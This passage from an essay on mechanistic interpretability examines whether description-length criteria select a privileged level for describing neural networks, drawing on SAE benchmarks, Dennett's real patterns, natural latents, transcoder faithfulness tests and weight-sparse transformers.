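Braun and colleagues suggest a way to avoid choosing a single point on the curve. At present, VPD mostly treats a subcomponent as either important or unimportant on a given input. But they say subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees, and an analyst who values brevity more will want to leave more of them out. They propose training a function that gives each subcomponent a cut-off for each input. The cut-off would be the exchange rate between length and accuracy at which the subcomponent drops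 out of the description.

A reader could then choose how detailed the description should be, from only the few subcomponents with the largest effects to enough of them to recover the original network's performance. Fractional importance values already allow this to some extent, as the different cut-offs in the table show, but Braun and colleagues didn't train them for this purpose.

With one cut-off per subcomponent, each short description has to be part of every longer one. This may reduce accuracy for some inputs, as it does when a division into halves has to be refined into thirds. One example might be two subcomponents that largely cancel each other. A short description could leave out both and a longer one could include both, but leaving out only one would reduce accuracy, so they would need the same cut-off.

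The dial also changes only how many parts the description includes. It doesn't replace several narrow parts with one broad part, as a small dictionary does when it has a single latent for all punctuation. If a level of description is a choice of units, the dial offers many resolutions within one level. Getting coarser units would take another step, such as clustering the subcomponents, and that step has its own resolution setting.

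Such cut-offs could also be used to test directly for preferred points. If they were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, the network would resemble the Gaussian source, and no stopping point would be better than another. If they fell into groups separated by wide gaps, an analyst could set the trade-off anywhere within a gap and get the same description.

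## Is the chosen level a fact about the network or about the code?

A wide gap between cut-offs would be evidence for a preferred level only if other analysts found it too. Before counting bits, an analyst has to choose a code, a numerical precision, a set of inputs, a distortion measure, a tolerance, and what to treat as one object. Each choice can change which description is shortest.

### Two dictionaries and two million tokens

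Take two invented dictionaries for a layer with 768 activations, trained to equal loss, measured as squared error. Dictionary A has 4,096 entries, of which 64 are active on an average token. Dictionary B has 32,768 entries, of which 48 are active. At 7 bits per value, the simple estimate gives

$$\text{A: } 64\times(7+12)=1{,}216 \text{ bits per token,}\qquad \text{B: } 48\times(7+15)=1{,}056 .$$

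B saves 160 bits on every token, but it has 28,672 more entries than A. At 5,376 bits each, the sender has to transmit about 154 million extra bits for those entries, so B gives the shorter description only above about 960,000 tokens.

A researcher who studies one behaviour of the network with 10,000 prompts of 50 tokens would therefore choose A, while one who studies the same network with the 300 million tokens on which Bloom trained the GPT-2 dictionaries would choose B.

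A privileged level can depend on the kind of text, because a network may use different mechanisms for legal text and for poetry. It should not depend on the amount of text, which only reflects how long somebody ran the network. Leaving the dictionary out of the description length removes the dependence on amount, but then a lookup table has the shortest description.

The other choices can change the result too. The next table starts from two million tokens, where B wins, and changes one choice at a time. The figures are all invented and give the total length in millions of bits, including the dictionary.

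| What changes | A | B | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,454 | 2,288 | B |
| Code: the sender leaves out the order of the active latents | 1,861 | 1,882 | A |
| Precision: numbers in the dictionary take 16 bits instead of 7 | 2,482 | 2,515 | A |
| Inputs: on legal text, B needs 58 active latents | 2,454 | 2,728 | A |
| Distortion: to match A in KL divergence, B needs 56 | 2,454 | 2,640 | A |
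| Tolerance: with more error allowed, A needs 40 and B needs 34 | 1,542 | 1,672 | A |
| Object: the tokens come from 12 layers, each with its own dictionary instead of a shared one | 2,696 | 4,226 | A |

Published methods already use different codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues' simple estimate includes the order of the active latents, while Fel and colleagues' formula for image models leaves it out. The two methods would therefore select different dictionaries for the same layer.

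All of these reversals are possible because B's total starts only 7% shorter than the other. The rule for addition modulo 113 is 37 times shorter than the table of answers, so that ranking is much harder to reverse by changing the code.

### What the invariance theorem protects

There is a theorem on exactly this question. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string, the length of its shortest program, depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

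$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c \quad\text{for every string } x .$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in the language $U$. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in $V$ turns it into a program in $U$, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program prints. An interpreter for $U$ written in $V$ does the same in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, rely on this result when they treat compressibility as objective.

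For small objects, the constant $c$ is too large for the theorem to help. A change of language could lengthen one explanation by up to $c$ and shorten its rival by up to $c$, so their ranking is guaranteed only if the lengths differ by more than $2c$. With 100 exceptions, the addition rule is about 84,700 bits shorter than the table. The theorem guarantees that the rule stays shorter only if both interpreters are under about 42,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A real change of language would probably alter the lengths much less than this worst case. But rival accounts of the same mechanism, such as two versions of the "clock" algorithm, might differ by only a few hundred bits, and then the theorem can't guarantee their ranking.

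With more data, the constant matters less. At a billion tokens, B's description would be about 160 billion bits shorter than A's, and no interpreter needs to be that long. But the theorem makes only the length of the shortest program nearly independent of the language, and neither dictionary is a shortest program. Under almost any language, the shortest known program for GPT-2's activations would contain GPT-2 and the text, and no dictionary. The theorem therefore doesn't rank descriptions that have to consist of readable parts.

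Nothing similar holds for restricted codes, because a sender who may transmit only addresses and values can't put an interpreter in front of the message. Leaving out the order of the latents saves about 297 bits per token for A and 203 for B, so the difference between the code that includes the order and the one that omits it grows with the data instead of staying below a constant.

There is also an old worry that someone could rig a language so that a single symbol prints the whole of GPT-2. Suñé and Martínez mention the usual reply, which is to allow only universal machines too small to have such a network built in. This requires a measure of a machine's size, but counting its states and symbols seems harmless enough.

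### Patterns that several descriptions can capture

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked when a pattern is really there and answered by counting bits. His examples are six black-and-white pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, with more random noise in some than in others. Without noise, a picture shows five black bars.

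Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this method is no shorter. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone can find that description.

The word "some" makes this test less sensitive to the code. Suppose a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour. The first code that comes to mind, a list of the 225 wrong dots' addresses, takes about 2,200 bits, far more than the 900 bits of the picture itself. But an ideal code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the bars pass the test. Dennett makes a related point about format. If the dots are rewritten as hexadecimal digits, with four dots to a digit, the bars are no longer visible because groups of four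 don't line up with runs of ten, but someone who knows how to look can still find them.

He also rules out shortening the message by giving each picture a name. The letter "F" is much shorter than 900 bits, but a system that can name every possible picture needs names of up to 900 bits. The dictionary is counted in a description length for the same reason.

Several patterns can pass the test on the same data. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown finds some regularity in what Jones calls noise and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both can get rich by betting on what comes next, though Jones can calculate faster and place more bets. The better pattern to use depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the user can put in.

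In a more radical case, two interpretations of one person's beliefs agree on most of her behaviour but not on whether she will kill herself. Donald Davidson had compared such interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two interpretations make different predictions. Each may predict well in the long run, with no further fact to decide between them, and he concludes that there can be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in the same data. One could apply this distinction to dictionaries from different random seeds, which are like two temperature scales if they differ only in how they divide a shared region, but are rivals if they predict different effects of an intervention.

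Dennett's best example for interpretability is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off. As in a trained network, the lowest level is completely known. Yet people describe the grid in terms of "gliders", groups of five cells that travel across it, and "eaters" that destroy them. One could build a computer that plays chess out of such parts, with some $10^{13}$ cells. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by thinking about chess instead of updating trillions of cells. The prediction would be less reliable, since a stray glider might break the machine.

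The starting grid and the rule already determine the whole history, so a description in terms of chess may save no bits if the receiver wants the exact history. But it saves an enormous amount of calculation for someone who wants to know the next move. Researchers could have equally good reasons to describe a network at a level that doesn't minimise description length.

### A stricter test and a more generous one

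James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to admit fewer patterns. In a 2007 book, which Suñé and Martínez quote, they required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that one can use it to calculate something about unobserved cases. They also set a condition based on logical depth, the number of steps a shortest program takes to produce its output. A real pattern $P$ must carry information about some data $D$ in an encoding with less logical depth than a bit-by-bit copy of $D$, and no physically possible device may be able to calculate $D$ from another real pattern with less logical depth than $P$. This last requirement is supposed to exclude redundant patterns, which one could ignore without losing any information about the world.

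Suñé and Martínez show that the criterion fails to exclude redundant patterns, at least when Kolmogorov complexity replaces logical depth. They join three random strings $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ of 200 megabytes each into one string $A$, and use two copies of $A$ as the data. Then they make a string $Q$ from $A_1$ and 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. $Q$ is redundant because $A_1$ contains everything that $Q$ reveals about the data. But $Q$ still counts as real, because it carries information about the data and nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce the data in full.

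Their repair is to call $Q$ dispensable if there is a less complex pattern $P$ that makes it useless:

$$K(D\mid P,Q)=K(D\mid P)\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)<K(Q).$$

This criterion excludes $Q$, because $A_1$ is simpler and $Q$ adds nothing to it. But it allows overlapping patterns of different sizes. $A$ and $A_1$ both remain, although $A_1$ is part of $A$, because no simpler string can fully replace either. A criterion designed to remove redundancy can therefore still count a whole and its parts as equally real. Which patterns count as real also depends on the data. Suñé and Martínez point out that any random string becomes a real pattern in a dataset that consists of two copies of it, so they want to allow only datasets from actual research.

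McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, reads Ladyman and Ross differently, as allowing at most one real pattern per dataset. The example with $Q$ counts against this reading. His own view is the most permissive one possible, because any dataset is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder, and he sees no objective way to decide which of these patterns are real. His example is the height of the sea. Because the earth rotates, the sea's surface follows an ellipsoid about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity makes it some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and currents, tides and weather add much smaller differences. Relative to each pattern, the finer ones are noise, but oceanographers have found causes for all of them.

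McAllister also argues against using compression as the test. Suppose one cause produces the pattern that compresses the data best. If the other causes change, the noise changes too, and a pattern without a cause of its own may now compress the data better, even though the first cause still does what it did before. So the best-compressing pattern depends partly on what else is in the data.

This is a good objection to inferring causes directly from compressed data, but his conclusion that every pattern is real is harder to accept. He argues that since the world causes the whole dataset, some set of causes must be responsible for any component of it. But if three causes contribute 1, 2 and 4 units to a measurement of 7, their subsets add up to only eight different amounts, while 7 can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Someone studying a network, unlike an oceanographer,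 can also remove a supposed component and see whether the network behaves as predicted, as adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) does with its masks.

### Simplicity in which language?

A similar dispute arose over laws of nature. The philosopher David Lewis held that the laws are the regularities in the system of truths about the world that best balances simplicity and strength. He also saw a problem with this account. For any system, however complicated, we can invent a predicate $F$ that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the system is true. "Everything is $F$" is then as strong as the whole system and could hardly be simpler, so simplicity can't help us choose between systems unless we restrict the language.

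Lewis replied that the basic words must stand for perfectly natural properties, roughly those that mark real similarities between things. Critics object that nobody can check whether the words of our best science do this. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed accepting that the best system is relative to the choice of basic kinds, so biology and physics can each have their own laws. Barry Loewer suggested judging language and theory together by how well they serve the aims of science.

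For networks, $F$ corresponds to a dictionary with a single entry that means "whatever this network does". MDL counts the bits needed to define the vocabulary as part of the description length. Defining $F$ takes as many bits as stating the system it abbreviates, so using it saves nothing. The same problem arises for the language in which the definition is written, but fixing that language at the start at least prevents anyone from adding words without counting the bits needed to define them.

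Sometimes a new language clearly shortens the total description, even counting the bits needed to define the language. The network that multiplies modulo 113 looked complicated until its analysts used the version of the Fourier transform that suits multiplication. To define that version, the sender names a number whose powers run through all 112 nonzero remainders, which takes under 7 bits, and adds a short program. The weights can then be described with a few frequencies instead of nearly all of them. Because this shortens the description by far more than the definition adds, it is evidence about the network, whichever language the analyst started with.

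The gap between two dictionaries of linear directions is much smaller. The usual code for them includes something like Lewis's restriction, because using it means assuming that networks store information linearly. An analyst could test that assumption, or could follow Cohen and Callender and claim only to have the best linear description. With the more limited claim, the analyst would need a further argument to compare the best linear dictionary with the best set of weight components.

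### Agreement between observers

One could also ask which concepts different observers are bound to share, instead of which description is shortest. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical condition for this. Its latents are hidden variables in a probability model, such as the unknown bias of a die, not entries in a dictionary.

They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable mediates if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once its value is known, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. It is redundant if $X_1$ alone is enough to work it out, and so is $X_2$ alone. A natural latent $\Lambda$ satisfies both conditions:

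$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large portion is enough to estimate the temperature accurately. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no further information about a distant one.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob can calculate it from any variable of his own that also mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ can share information only through Bob's variable, and both determine Alice's variable, so Bob's variable must contain the information about it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, since each mediates trivially, and Alice's variable has to be redundant to be calculable from either one.

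The result also holds approximately. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first. The remaining uncertainty averages only 0.058 bits, mostly from the possibility that the coin is almost fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

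Every variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines the natural latent, so none can have lower entropy. When a natural latent exists, it is therefore the shortest summary of what $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, and a compression criterion restricted to such summaries would select it. The test also gives a reason to expect other observers to find the same latent, which compression alone does not.

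The guarantee applies only when a natural latent exists, and often none does. If $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, and no variable satisfies both conditions exactly. The observers must also agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Temperature no longer accounts for everything two portions of gas share if they are next to each other. In a network, $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be two halves of a layer, two places in a text or two layers, and each division could have a different natural latent or none. Wentworth and Lorell measure their approximation errors by KL divergence, which is another choice of metric.

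The test also does not determine how to divide information into units. Two natural latents for the same observables determine each other, so they carry the same information, but they may divide it differently. If colour and shape together formed a natural latent, so would a list of the nine coloured shapes. The joint code for two dictionaries had the same limitation, since it was equally long for both. *Natural Latents* contains proofs and the coin example but no test on a neural network.

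### One level, several, or a continuum

One argument for a single privileged level is that a network that generalises has picked up some structure from its data, and the computation that exploits this structure existed before anyone tried to describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the ideal account of this computation the "ur-explanation" and hold that it is unique. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at every layer. On this view, compression is only a way of searching for the right account, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original. If two codes select different descriptions, at least one code is a poor guide to the right account. Researchers can find out which by intervening on the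 network, because they can inspect all its values.

A complete copy of the network matches it at every layer, and so does a good description in terms of neurons or features. We can therefore use faithfulness to rule out false explanations, but not to choose among true ones at different levels of detail. That choice requires brevity or some other criterion, which makes it depend on the code again.

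Those who expect several levels can accept that each describes something real. He et al. use deception by a language model as an example. One can ask what counts as successful deception, how the model represents the truth and combines it with other information when it deceives, or which components carry this out. An answer to one of these questions isn't just a less detailed version of an answer to another. The levels also constrain one another, since the task and the abilities of the components each rule out some algorithms. So a level isn't just a matter of taste, even if the choice between levels depends on the question. The position becomes weaker if any choice of units counts as a level, because then it predicts nothing. Its defenders need a test that few levels pass, such as giving a description much shorter than the next finer one.

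Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach a related conclusion from causal inference. They argue that evidence can narrow the possible explanations to a class that no available experiment can tell apart, but never to a single one. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them. An analyst can claim only what all the remaining explanations have in common. New experiments can shrink the class, which gives anyone who believes in a single correct level something to aim for, but Joshi and colleagues don't expect it to shrink to a unique truth.

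For a continuum, the strongest argument is that finer description may keep paying off at a steady rate. Suppose, as an invented model, that a dictionary with $D$ entries takes $cD^{-\gamma}$ bits per token more than the best possible dictionary, and that each entry takes $k$ bits to send. For $N$ tokens, the total is shortest at

$$D=\left(\frac{\gamma cN}{k}\right)^{1/(1+\gamma)} .$$

The best width then grows smoothly with the amount of text, and no width is special. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the best dictionary for ten times as much text is 4.6 times as wide. Dictionaries A and B would be arbitrary points on this curve, and the crossover at 960,000 tokens would arise only because nobody trained one of intermediate width. McAllister's many ways of dividing data into pattern and noise fit this picture well, but the sea fits it less well because its patterns have distinct causes at very different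 scales. Discrete mechanisms may also produce a smooth curve, if there are enough of them and they vary gradually in importance.

The three positions lead to different expectations about what happens when analysts change their choices.

| Change | One privileged level | Several levels | A continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable code | The same units win | One of a few candidates wins | The best size shifts slightly |
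| A looser tolerance | The same units win over a wide range | The winner jumps to a coarser candidate | The best size shrinks gradually |
| More text of the same kind | The winner stops changing | The winner jumps to a finer candidate | The best size keeps growing |

Testing whether the chosen level is a fact about the network or about the code requires choosing repeatedly from the same set of descriptions under different codes, tolerances and amounts of text. The set must be fine-grained enough to tell a jump in the chosen level from a gradual shift. Ayonrinde and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits used one code, one tolerance and one dataset.

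## Are shorter descriptions easier to understand and more useful?

Every criterion so far counts things such as bits, active parts or arithmetic operations, rather than measuring understanding. Researchers count these because they expect a short description to be easier to read and use. *Evaluating Explanations* treats compression and comprehension as closely linked, and the parsimony criterion of Gauderis and colleagues accepts a shorter diagram only if it saves at least as many bits as interpreting it adds. Several experiments now bear on this expectation, mostly by comparing an SAE's size and error with how well it performs on other measures.

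### Eight tests for SAEs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M and put them through eight tests. The SAEs were of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, of which 20 to 1,000 were active on an average token. One test measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. Another, automated interpretability, has a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new texts activate it. Two more measure absorption and whether suppressing some latents makes the model forget dangerous biology without losing other knowledge. The other four ask whether latents isolate concepts:

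- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier for a concept, such as sentiment, on only the one, two or five most relevant latents.
- RAVEL copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has confused profession with gender, and checks whether deleting a few gender latents corrects it.
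- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

At equal width and sparsity, the SAE with the smaller error is the better compressor. Matryoshka SAEs were mediocre by this standard, coming fifth of the seven types at preserving the model's predictions with fewer than 100 active latents. But with 40 to 200 active latents, they scored best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

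The plain SAE with an L1 penalty preserved predictions worst of all, but with 65,000 latents and more than 200 active, it gave the best results of any SAE when the probe could use only one latent.

Dictionary size had mixed effects. Increasing it from 4,000 to 65,000 latents adds four bits to each address and reduces the error. It also raised the automated interpretability scores, so single latents became easier to describe. But absorption and SCR got worse for most types of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues suspect the cause is feature splitting, which can spread a concept over many latents that are each easy to read. Someone who wants to remove the concept then has to find them all.

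No single level of sparsity was best on every test. Fewer active latents often improved results on automated interpretability, while more active latents improved them on RAVEL, TPP and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise. They don't combine the tests into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Their contributions list says three of them also explored a description-length test, but it isn't one of the eight tests.

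### How reliable are the tests?

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. David Chanin, who helped build the suite, later audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. These are two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs had scored best.

He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On TPP with 50 latents deleted, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have had to differ by at least 0.083 for a single comparison to be meaningful. RAVEL's overall score varied far less, with a threshold of 0.004, and the threshold for automated interpretability was 0.016.

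Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. The SCR and TPP scores computed by deleting 500 latents fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He takes this as proof that the measures are faulty. But training an SAE means reducing its error at a given sparsity, so his inference assumes that better compression makes a better SAE, which is the question at issue. The scores could also have fallen because the SAEs became less useful as they compressed better.

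He has independent evidence that SCR itself is at fault. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could measure directly how well each SAE had recovered them. When SCR deleted many latents, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse.

Small differences between SAEs are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 when he compared very different SAEs, but 0.08 for the four similar variants.

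Without SCR and TPP, the evidence that a worse compressor can be more useful comes mainly from RAVEL and absorption. RAVEL's overall score is one of the most repeatable, and the difference in absorption was large in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment. So the Matryoshka result probably still holds, but these tests can't yet show whether saving another 5% of the bits is useful.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

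A short, readable description is also not always the best tool for a job. The usual way to detect a concept in a network is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations of a layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that every SAE beat a probe restricted to a few raw activations, which was right about 65% of the time. That is a weak baseline, since an engineer can use all the activations. On several tasks in the suite, methods that don't use SAEs did better.

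*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information about a concept that the activations lack, but they might make the concept easier to find when data are poor. The paper therefore included settings with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

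These results are evidence against using SAEs to detect concepts that someone can already name and label. They are less informative about discovery, where nobody has labels yet and a list of readable latents may suggest what to look for.

Braun and colleagues also gave the weight decomposition one practical trial, editing a single subcomponent by hand to change which character their small language model predicts in emoticons. The edit worked to some extent, but they acknowledge a gap between it and conventional fine-tuning. They say they picked the example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They see more promise for such edits where labelled examples are scarce.

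### Readable latents in random networks

If a short, readable description is evidence that a network has learned something, an untrained network shouldn't have one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on several versions with random weights. One version kept the trained model's token embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token, while others randomised those as well. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

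To score a latent, the study had a language model write a description of it. A judge then saw texts with some tokens marked and decided whether the marks fitted the description. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference, so the scores seem to get worse at separating trained from random models as model size increases.

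The SAEs also often reconstructed activations about equally well for trained and untrained networks. Heap and colleagues fixed the number of active latents at 32 and gave each SAE 64 times as many latents as the layer has activations, which is 262,144 latents for the largest model. With 7 bits for each value and 18 bits to identify each active latent, the description takes $32\times(7+18)=800$ bits per token. Sending the layer's 4,096 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 28,672 bits. The SAE therefore makes the description about 36 times shorter whether or not the network is trained, and the similar reconstruction errors do little to distinguish the two cases.

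The likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Any particular word is rare, and a random network scrambles each word without erasing which word it was, so an SAE can recover it from the activations. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may make their inputs sparser. They show with small models that both explanations are possible, but they don't decide between them.

One measure, the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. This entropy is low if a latent responds to only one or two words. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, and the readable latents were mostly detectors for single tokens.

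An SAE can correctly find such latents in a random network, because the network's activations do contain the words. But a short description of activations is evidence of structure somewhere in the text and the network combined. Comparing the 800 bits with the 28,672 therefore doesn't show that training produced the structure. A researcher would have to show that the trained network's activations compress better than the random one's, or that the latents do something that random weights couldn't produce.

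Sutter and colleagues similarly found that proposed algorithms fitted untrained networks when the map between algorithm and activations was flexible enough. In their case the fit came from the map's flexibility, but the method here is an ordinary SAE with a linear decoder, so restricting the code to simple, additive parts isn't enough to prevent the problem.

### Short, accurate and wrong

An explanation can have few parts, reproduce the network's output, and still describe a computation that the network doesn't perform. Suppose one layer of a network outputs 10 and the next adds 5, which makes 15. A researcher replaces the first layer with a substitute that outputs 9 and the second with one that adds 6, which also makes 15. Because the substitutes' errors cancel, the researcher notices them only after running the second substitute on the real first layer's output and getting 16 instead of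 15.

Transcoders trained on a network's final output can do the same. Braun and colleagues found this when they compared transcoders with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), replacing all four neuron layers at once. VPD had a lower prediction loss for its size than transcoders trained layer by layer, under all three ways of counting active parts. They needed three counts because one subcomponent, one ordinary latent and one cross-layer latent are different amounts of machinery. *Evaluating Explanations* warns that it is often unclear what should count as one entity.

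VPD lost that lead once the transcoders were also trained on the final output, as VPD is. With 16 active latents per layer, the best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The researchers then changed how they inserted the substitutes. When several layers have substitutes, each substitute can read either the original network's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier substitutes. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. A faithful copy of each layer should do about equally well in all three cases.

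| How the transcoders were trained | Rise in loss when tested the same way | Rise in loss when tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| On the original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors present |
| With earlier errors present | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, on the original activations |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four layers replaced |

The transcoders in the first row lost 0.18 nats with 32 active latents per layer. The range of 2.9 to 3.5 covers transcoders with 8, 16 and 32. Changing the test adds no latents or addresses, so the description stays the same length. But the extra bits needed to encode the text with the model's predictions rise from about a quarter of a bit per token to between four and five.

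Braun and colleagues explain the failure in much the same way as in the example with 9 and 6. A transcoder that always receives earlier errors learns to correct for them in addition to imitating its own layer. When those errors are removed, it still makes the corrections, which are no longer needed. Transcoders trained on the original activations have the opposite problem, because they were never trained on inputs containing those errors.

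VPD's loss rose by a similar amount in all three tests, between 0.32 and 0.42. It was this stable partly because its pieces add up to the original weights and still run through the original neurons, so they can't learn a different kind of function. Its training also helped, because it switches off random subsets of pieces in random matrices, which resembles all three tests. That resemblance makes the stability less surprising, and adversarial masks still break VPD. With the same cut-off for importance, replacing all 24 weight matrices raised the loss by only 0.23, and this lower figure is unexplained.

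Checking only whether the final output is within a tolerance can't detect errors that cancel each other out. Testing each part separately would detect them, as would mixing substitutes with original layers in combinations not used in training.

### Spotting the intruder

The same comparison included a test of readability called intruder detection. A language model is given several inputs that activate a latent or subcomponent, plus one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. This is easy if the activating inputs share an obvious theme. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

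VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained to imitate each layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. This is a respectable result because layer-by-layer transcoders are a strong baseline. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that a language model could use short descriptions to predict transcoder activations more accurately than SAE activations.

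The two kinds of transcoder are another example of the better compressor being harder to understand. Training on the final output gave a better trade-off between the number of active latents and prediction loss, at least when the test matched the training, but it made the latents less coherent. If latents partly correct one another's errors, there may be no simple theme that describes when each one is active.

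On the other hand, leaving out weak activity helped. VPD did well on the intruder test only when Braun and colleagues raised the cut-off for causal importance from 0 to 0.1, which made the intruders much easier to find. In this case, the shorter description was clearly more readable and barely less accurate.

Intruder detection and automated interpretability both use a language model as judge, and both test only how well it can recognize what activates a part. A part that detects the word "the" would therefore score very well. Neither test shows how a part affects the output or works with other parts, so neither would have revealed the transcoders' compensating errors.

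### Training a network to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them all.

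They tested the networks on simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. They fixed every neuron or channel outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the input, and measured the circuit's size by the number of connections left. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks.

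The circuit for the quotation-mark task is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another responds differently to single and double ones. An attention head later in the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the network predicts the matching mark.

This is some of the best evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to understand, because people could read the whole computation and not just a list of active parts. But the tasks were easy, and the researchers chose ones for which they could already guess what a sensible algorithm might look like.

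At a fixed size, a sparser network predicts text less well. Making the network larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability. A small circuit in a sparse network also doesn't explain how an existing model works, because the existing model may do the same task, such as closing quotation marks, in a different way. Gao and colleagues have tried linking sparse networks to existing ones layer by layer, but describe the results as preliminary.

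### Bits for a reader with limited time

A short description may be hard to use because it leaves too much for the reader to work out, as the message "run GPT-2 on this text" does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that limits how much the reader must work out.

It is a two-part code with a time limit $T$. Among all programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within $T$ steps, take the one with the shortest total:

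$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P\text{ runs within }T}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 P(X)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of the data, $S_T(X)=|P^\star|$, is the length of the selected program. The time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P^\star(X)]$, is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer limited to time $T$ can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

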